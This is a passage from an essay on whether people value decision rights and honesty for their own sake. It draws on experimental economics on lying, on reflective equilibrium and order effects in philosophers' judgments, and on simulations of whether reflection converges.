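Experimental economists test whether people will pay more for something than its consequences are worth. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied the right to make a decision oneself. They point out that clean evidence that people value this right for its own sake is hard to get. For example, a manager who won't let a colleague choose a supplier may expect him to choose badly.

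To measure the value of the right to decide itself, a researcher has to subtract the value of the results. Suppose the manager can keep a risky decision or hand it to her colleague, and the researcher improves the terms of handing it over until she likes both options equally. Each option is a gamble with known chances and prizes. Later the researcher offers her the same two gambles with no decision to make. If the gamble from keeping the decision is worth £10 to her and the gamble from handing it over is worth £12, she was willing to give up £2 to decide for herself.

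Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of their participants valued decision rights beyond any instrumental benefit. They suggest this may explain why managers value power, why some people choose to work for themselves, and why it is often hard to move a decision from one person to another.

The manager's £2 might be a mistake. Valuing the gambles separately guards against some errors, because if she misjudges a probability, she will probably misjudge it both times. But it doesn't guard against an error she makes only when she is in charge, such as believing she can influence a matter of luck.

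Even if the manager makes no mistake, the right to decide may not be a terminal value for her. Economists can call a value intrinsic when the results of the decision don't account for it, but the experiment rules out only the benefits that the researcher measured. She might want to decide because she hates taking orders, or because she would feel worse about a loss that somebody else caused. She might also have learned over many years that being in charge is usually to her advantage, and still feel that way in a laboratory where it isn't.

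### Telling the truth when nobody can check

Experiments on lying come closest to the woman's case. In a common design, a person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher reports earn more money. The researcher can't tell whether any one person lied, but can compare a large group's reports with what honest people would report.

Suppose each participant earns £1 for every spot they report. Honest people would earn £3.50 on average, and people who cared only about money would all report a six and earn £6. If the average is £4, participants have gained an average of 50p each by lying, a fifth of the £2.50 they could have gained.

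*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 experiments in economics, psychology and sociology, and reports that people lie "surprisingly little". Economists had long assumed that people would misreport private information whenever it paid. The assumption that people care only about money therefore fails badly, but many other explanations for their honesty remain. A participant might dislike lying, or dislike looking like a liar.

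Participants can look like liars even when nobody can check their reports. Suppose 60 people roll a die and 20 report a six. Only about 10 probably rolled one, so an observer should think that anyone who reports a six has about an even chance of being honest. Someone who reports a two is almost certainly telling the truth, because nobody would lie to earn less. A participant who cares about her reputation therefore has a reason not to claim a six.

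The rule from the accounts case can include this motive. Let *r* be the worth a person places on being seen as honest, and *s* the amount by which a lie would lower the chance that others think her honest. If trust is not otherwise at stake, she tells the truth if

*h* + *rs* > *c*

Suppose a lie would gain a participant something worth 3 to her but lower her apparent chance of being honest from 1 to 0.5. A participant with *h* = 4 and *r* = 0 tells the truth because she values honesty. One with *h* = 0 and *r* = 10 also tells the truth, but because she would lose 5 by looking dishonest. If the researcher mixes the reports so that nobody can link them to individuals, *s* falls to zero. The first participant still tells the truth, but the second now lies.

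Abeler and colleagues worked out what a wide range of explanations predict, then ran new experiments to test the predictions that differ. Their evidence suggests that people have two main motives, wanting to be honest and wanting to be seen as honest. This is good evidence that many people mind lying itself, since concern for reputation was evidently not enough to explain the results. But the conclusion depends on which explanations the researchers compared, and it describes people in general, so the woman might have either motive or both.

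The two motives also reveal a flaw in the example of the undiscoverable mistake. If the woman conceals the mistake, nobody will think less of her. But if she reports it, her client and her colleague will see that she is honest even when she doesn't have to be. She could give up her bonus to win their admiration, without valuing honesty for itself. Someone who rolls a die in private can't win admiration this way, because an honest report of a four looks the same as a dishonest one.

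She can remove the admiration from the case by imagining that she corrects the figures silently. The client will never learn that they were wrong, and the firm will cancel her bonus with a note that she finished late, so she would get no credit for honesty and would look a little less competent. If she would still correct the figures, she isn't doing it to be seen as honest by other people.

She might still want to see herself as honest. An experimenter can hide her report from others, but she will still know what she did. The imaginary pill that erases her memory would prevent that, but no such pill exists, so this part of the test has to remain a thought experiment. She could also be correcting the figures out of habit, or because she thinks it would be disrespectful to leave the client with false ones. In a laboratory, a participant may tell the truth because she doubts that the die roll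 is private, or because she thinks it would be unfair to take the researcher's money. The prizes are also often small, so even a faint dislike of lying is enough to outweigh them.

The die roll is also a poor way to learn about one particular person. If the woman reports a six, a researcher learns almost nothing, since an honest person rolls a six one time in six. The researcher could ask her to roll many times, because an honest person would report five sixes in a row only about once in 7,776 attempts. But then her reports could expose her as a liar, and if she realises this, she has a reason to tell the truth even if she cares only about looking honest.

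## Does reflection reach the same values from any starting point?

If the woman with the accounts can't tell from her choices why she is honest, she can go back to thinking it over. She can look for a reflective equilibrium, or ask what a better-informed version of herself would want. Either way, she has to consider cases, facts and arguments in some order, and a different order might lead her to a different answer. Joe Carlsmith raised this worry about idealised selves, and it applies equally to reflective equilibrium.

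Suppose a person would conclude that she values honesty for its own sake if she reflected in one order, but only for the sake of trust if she reflected in another. She may have valued honesty for itself all along and overlooked this in one of the two cases. But she may have had no settled value until she reflected, or reflection may have replaced the value she had. It would then be unclear whether either conclusion describes the values she began with.

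Rawls accepted that this could happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that which principles she settles on may depend on the course of her reflection. He set the matter aside, calling the method "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. That may be enough for a philosopher who doesn't claim to have found such truths, but it doesn't help the woman, because her question is psychological.

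Critics have described several ways reflection could fail to lead a person to a single equilibrium. David Copp observed in 1985 that a person can simply change her mind, even if the relevant facts stay the same. Haslett argued in 1987 that she may have several equilibria open to her at once, because she can fit principles and judgments together in different ways. A commenter in *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, an online discussion, adds that she may have none, if her conclusions keep changing as she revisits old arguments.

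The order of steps may also matter when extrapolating the wishes of a whole group. *CEV*, a forum post about Yudkowsky's proposal, says that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may behave much alike in everyday life but would redesign the universe in very different ways. Agreement therefore gets harder the further one extrapolates, and the post recommends finding what people agree on before extrapolating it.

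### A second equilibrium for the honest woman

To reach her earlier equilibrium, in which she valued honesty for its own sake, the woman wrote down all four of her judgments before comparing any principles. The judgments were Accounts, Shredder (the mistake nobody could discover), Deathbed (the comforting lie she would regret) and Party (the fib she would not regret).

Suppose that she begins with only Accounts and Party. The trust principle, that honesty matters to her only for the sake of trust, fits both. The honesty principle conflicts with Party, so she adopts the trust principle. It implies that she would have no reason to report a mistake if nobody could discover it and the client was about to shred the accounts. Stated this abstractly, the conclusion seems sensible to her.

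A week later she pictures the shredder vividly and feels that she ought to report the mistake after all. But this is a single reaction against a principle that has worked well so far. She has also read that a mind can store an aversion that no longer serves any purpose, so she decides that the feeling is left over from her parents' punishments. When she later thinks about Deathbed, she explains her regret the same way.

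Her principle now agrees with her judgments about all four cases. Her belief about stored aversions comes from research on learning, so it also satisfies Daniels's independence constraint. If a friend reminds her of the shredder, she can reply that she has already explained that feeling. This equilibrium therefore seems as stable as the earlier one, but in it she would conceal a mistake that nobody could discover.

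The formal model of reflective equilibrium helps explain why the routes diverge. If she starts from all four judgments, her final score is 0.997 with the honesty principle and 0.989 with the trust principle. If she starts from only Accounts and Party, her score is 0.997 with the honesty principle and 1, the maximum, with the trust principle. Her score falls if she abandons judgments she started with, but not if she dismisses a reaction she has later. So her answer depends on whether she thought of Shredder and Deathbed before or after she chose a principle.

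She could reduce this risk by writing down her reactions to many cases before she considers any principle. She can't remove it entirely, because she won't think of every relevant case in advance.

### Simulated reflection

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the formal model to simulate reflection on a computer from 26,000 starting points. He generated 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences connected by five to eight random arguments, and drew two random sets of starting judgments for each topic. He then looked only at full equilibria, the strictest kind in the model.

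Of the 13,621 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) led to exactly one. The rest led to several, because two revisions sometimes scored equally well. The program breaks such ties at random, but Freivogel followed every branch.

Different starting points led to the same end point much less often. In 2,444 of the pairs, each starting point had a single end point, and the two end points were the same in only 648 of these pairs (27%). But reflection brought many pairs closer together. Freivogel calls two sets of judgments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Before reflection, 7% of the pairs were compatible, and afterwards 31% were. Of the pairs that began compatible, 17% ended up incompatible.

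Agreement was higher when Freivogel gave more weight to systematicity. At a weight of 0.55, 57% of the pairs ended up compatible, compared with 23% at 0.10, although he changed the other weights too. He thinks critics of reflective equilibrium often underestimate systematicity. But this agreement is less reassuring for someone trying to find her own values. If she has many terminal values, a strong preference for simple theories might lead her to the same wrong answer from every starting point.

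Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting judgments on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, and these led to only 22 different end points, so reflection ruled out a great deal. Yet on every topic, each sentence was part of some end point and its negation was part of another, so people with sufficiently different starting judgments could end up on opposite sides of any question. A single starting point left every question open in this way in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

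The 77% figure doesn't cover cases like the woman's, so it doesn't show that one person's reflection usually converges. The program compares whole theories or whole sets of commitments at each step, so it can't be influenced by which judgment it considers first. In the program, one starting point leads to several end points only because of ties, whereas the woman's routes diverged because she thought of some cases late. Freivogel also expects people to converge less than his program does, since a realistic topic can easily involve more than a hundred sentences.

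*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents another model, in which every individual is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how the individuals deliberated, a community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that reflection will produce moral agreement, but less of a problem for finding terminal values, because people may have different ones. If a method led everybody to the same values, that would be a reason to doubt it.

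### Order effects in philosophers

People, unlike Freivogel's program, usually think about cases one at a time. In an experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether reflection or expertise protects people from biased judgments. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Participants read two cases about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker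 in front of it. Some participants read a version of Push in which the hiker falls through a trapdoor instead.

Of the participants who read Switch first, 24% gave the two acts the same moral rating, compared with 45% of those who read Push first. People judged Push harshly in either order, but they judged Switch more harshly if they had just condemned Push. Since the order was random, we can infer that at least about a fifth of participants would have compared the acts differently if they had read them in the other order. The woman did something similar on her way to the honesty principle, when she changed her mind about Party to match her judgments of Shredder and Deathbed.

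The order of the cases affected philosophers no less than other academics. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the acts equally rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. This comparison gives no sign that specialists are less affected than other philosophers, though with only 99 specialists it is too small to show that they are more affected. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases were also no less affected.

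Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine different versions and descriptions of each case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other participants, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much.

Wording had an even larger effect. In other cases, participants chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble that would save the same number of people on average. When the options were described by how many people would "die", 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32% did when they were described by how many would "be saved". David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would give them a reason to prefer the certain option. Schwitzgebel and Cushman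 reply that experts presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact, yet the wording affected them as much as anyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people seeking a wide equilibrium could learn about order and framing effects and compensate for them. Knowing about these effects doesn't seem to be enough, since philosophers familiar with framing effects still showed them. A more promising precaution would be to go through the cases in several orders and treat any judgment that changes as unsettled.

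These experiments also provide weaker evidence about principles than about cases. In the 2012 experiment, the order of the cases shifted philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the later experiment, support was 59% after one order and 62% after the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A minute and a half is also too short to reach a wide reflective equilibrium. Months of thought might correct an early bias or build on it, as the woman's thinking built on whichever pair of cases she considered first.

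### Philosophers after years of reflection

Philosophers have years to think about such questions, but they remain divided. In a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 academic philosophers from around the world (23% of those invited), 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology (which emphasises duties), 31% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), and 37% virtue ethics (which emphasises character). Some chose more than one. They agreed more about the experience machine, which 77% would refuse to enter and 13% would enter.

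The question about the machine comes closest to being about philosophers' own values, while most of the others are about what is right or true. But even if the philosophers had all been describing their own values, their disagreement wouldn't show that any one of them could have reached a different answer, because they may have started from different judgments or have different values.

Changes over time are more relevant to a single person. Some of these philosophers had taken a similar survey in 2009, and the group's views on most questions shifted by less than two percentage points. The largest shift was 5.9 points towards not diverting the trolley in a case like Switch. Virtue ethics gained 4.4 points, and consequentialism lost 4.0.

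This fits the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds, but if fifty people move towards a view and fifty others move away from it, the net shift is zero even though a hundred people have changed their minds. A philosopher who has held the same view for eleven years may have reached the only equilibrium she could reach, or she may have spent those years defending the first one she found.

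### Judgments that survive every counter-argument

A person's considered view can be defined by how it would fare against all the relevant arguments, so that it doesn't depend on the order in which she considers them. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2019) proposes such a definition for analysts who advise people on decisions. One argument trumps another if the person thinks it makes the other ineffective. Her opinion may vary with her perspective, which includes her mood and the arguments she has in mind. An argument is decisive if no other argument trumps it from any perspective she could have. A proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it, and her deliberated judgment consists of all the justifiable propositions on the topic.

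In their example, a man expects rain because the forecast predicts it. He gives up this argument when he remembers that forecasts are often wrong, but he would accept the reply that they are right more often than not. An argument that includes all of these points may be decisive for him. If it is, the claim that it will rain is part of his deliberated judgment, even if he has heard only the objection and would now deny the claim.

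The idea is attractive for finding someone's values because the standards are the man's own. But it doesn't guarantee a single answer. If he trusts two forecasters equally and they contradict each other, both "it will rain" and "it won't rain" may be justifiable. It may also leave some propositions undecided. Suppose the objection "that's only habit" trumps the woman's argument from Shredder when she already holds the trust principle, but not when she holds the honesty principle. Then her argument isn't decisive, and unless she finds a better one, her deliberated judgment won't include the claim that she values honesty for itself.

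An analyst can't observe the woman from every possible perspective, so Cailloux and Meinard suggest building a model of her arguments and testing it by asking her questions. Suppose the model includes her reaction to Shredder as an argument that she values honesty for its own sake. The analyst asks whether she agrees that the reaction supports this claim, and whether any objection trumps it. If she thinks habit might explain the reaction, the analyst has to offer a reply that she accepts as trumping that objection. The reply might be that people are usually glad to lose a mere habit, whereas she would be sorry to lose this one. If the model leaves out the claim that she values honesty only for the sake of trust, the analyst must also answer every argument for that claim with a counter-argument she accepts.

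Cailloux and Meinard prove that a model which passes these tests captures her deliberated judgment if several conditions hold. One is that whenever she wavers over whether an objection succeeds, some further argument trumps that objection. This rules out wavering caused only by her mood or the order of the questions. Other conditions are that no chain of counter-arguments is endless, and that she can strengthen an argument by adding the answer to an objection.

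Given these conditions, every proposition is either justifiable or untenable, where untenable means that a decisive argument always trumps each argument for it. The theorem therefore assumes much of what someone worried about the effect of argument order would want to know. Cailloux and Meinard call the conditions "quite heroic", and they prove a version in which only a smaller set of arguments covering the topic must meet them. They suggest that an analyst could treat the conditions as hypotheses to test, or ask the person to commit herself to them. Testing would be more informative in the woman's case. An analyst could put the same arguments to her in different orders on different days, and see whether she gives the same answers about which ones succeed.

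### Can two end points both be justified?

Scanlon doesn't think that conflicting equilibria lead to relativism. In his view, conscientious reflection isn't enough to show that someone is justified in accepting her conclusions. If two people reach different conclusions, each should look for the point where they diverged. They may have started from different judgments, revised them differently or considered different principles. At each point they can ask who made the better decision, and perhaps change their minds. If they can find no fault with either route, Scanlon would say that both conclusions are justified, which he regards as pluralism, not relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that judging two views equally justified seems no less objective than judging one better.

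Freivogel also recommends pluralism, and suggests reporting an equilibrium together with the starting judgments, background arguments and weights that produced it. If the woman did this for both of her routes, she would see that they diverge at Shredder, where she either trusts her reaction or dismisses it as a habit. She could then look for evidence on that point, for example by asking whether she would be glad to be rid of the reaction.

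If she finds no such evidence, pluralism is harder to accept about her own values than about ethics, because she can't value honesty for its own sake and also value it *only* for the sake of trust. Two equally justified conclusions would mean either that she lacks the evidence to choose between them or that there is no fact yet about which is true. She can't tell which from Scanlon's reply.

### How to test whether one person's reflection converges

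A person who reflected from one starting point and then from another would remember the first attempt during the second, so a study would have to compare groups. Suppose a researcher recruits 600 accountants and records their immediate reactions to a dozen cases about honesty. Over the next two months, they all work through the same cases and arguments, writing down principles and revising them. Half, chosen at random, begin with cases like Shredder and Deathbed, while the other half begin with cases like Party and the argument about habit. The researcher then asks the accountants whether they value honesty for its own sake, and later gives them a chance to correct an error without telling anyone, when doing so would leave them worse off.

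Suppose 60% of those who began with Shredder say yes, compared with 35% of those who began with Party. Chance variation aside, the order must have determined the answer for at least 25% of people. If 50% say yes in both groups, the order may have made no difference, or it may have pushed equal numbers of people in opposite directions. The researcher could check this by using the accountants' immediate reactions to predict their final answers. If the same rule predicts nearly everyone's answer in both groups, the order can have changed only a few people's answers.

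She should then show each group how people in the other group reasoned, and question everyone again after six months and after a year. If the gap between the groups closes and individuals stop changing their answers, order only delayed their convergence. If the gap remains, some people have more than one stable end point. If individuals keep changing their answers between interviews, they may not have a stable end point.
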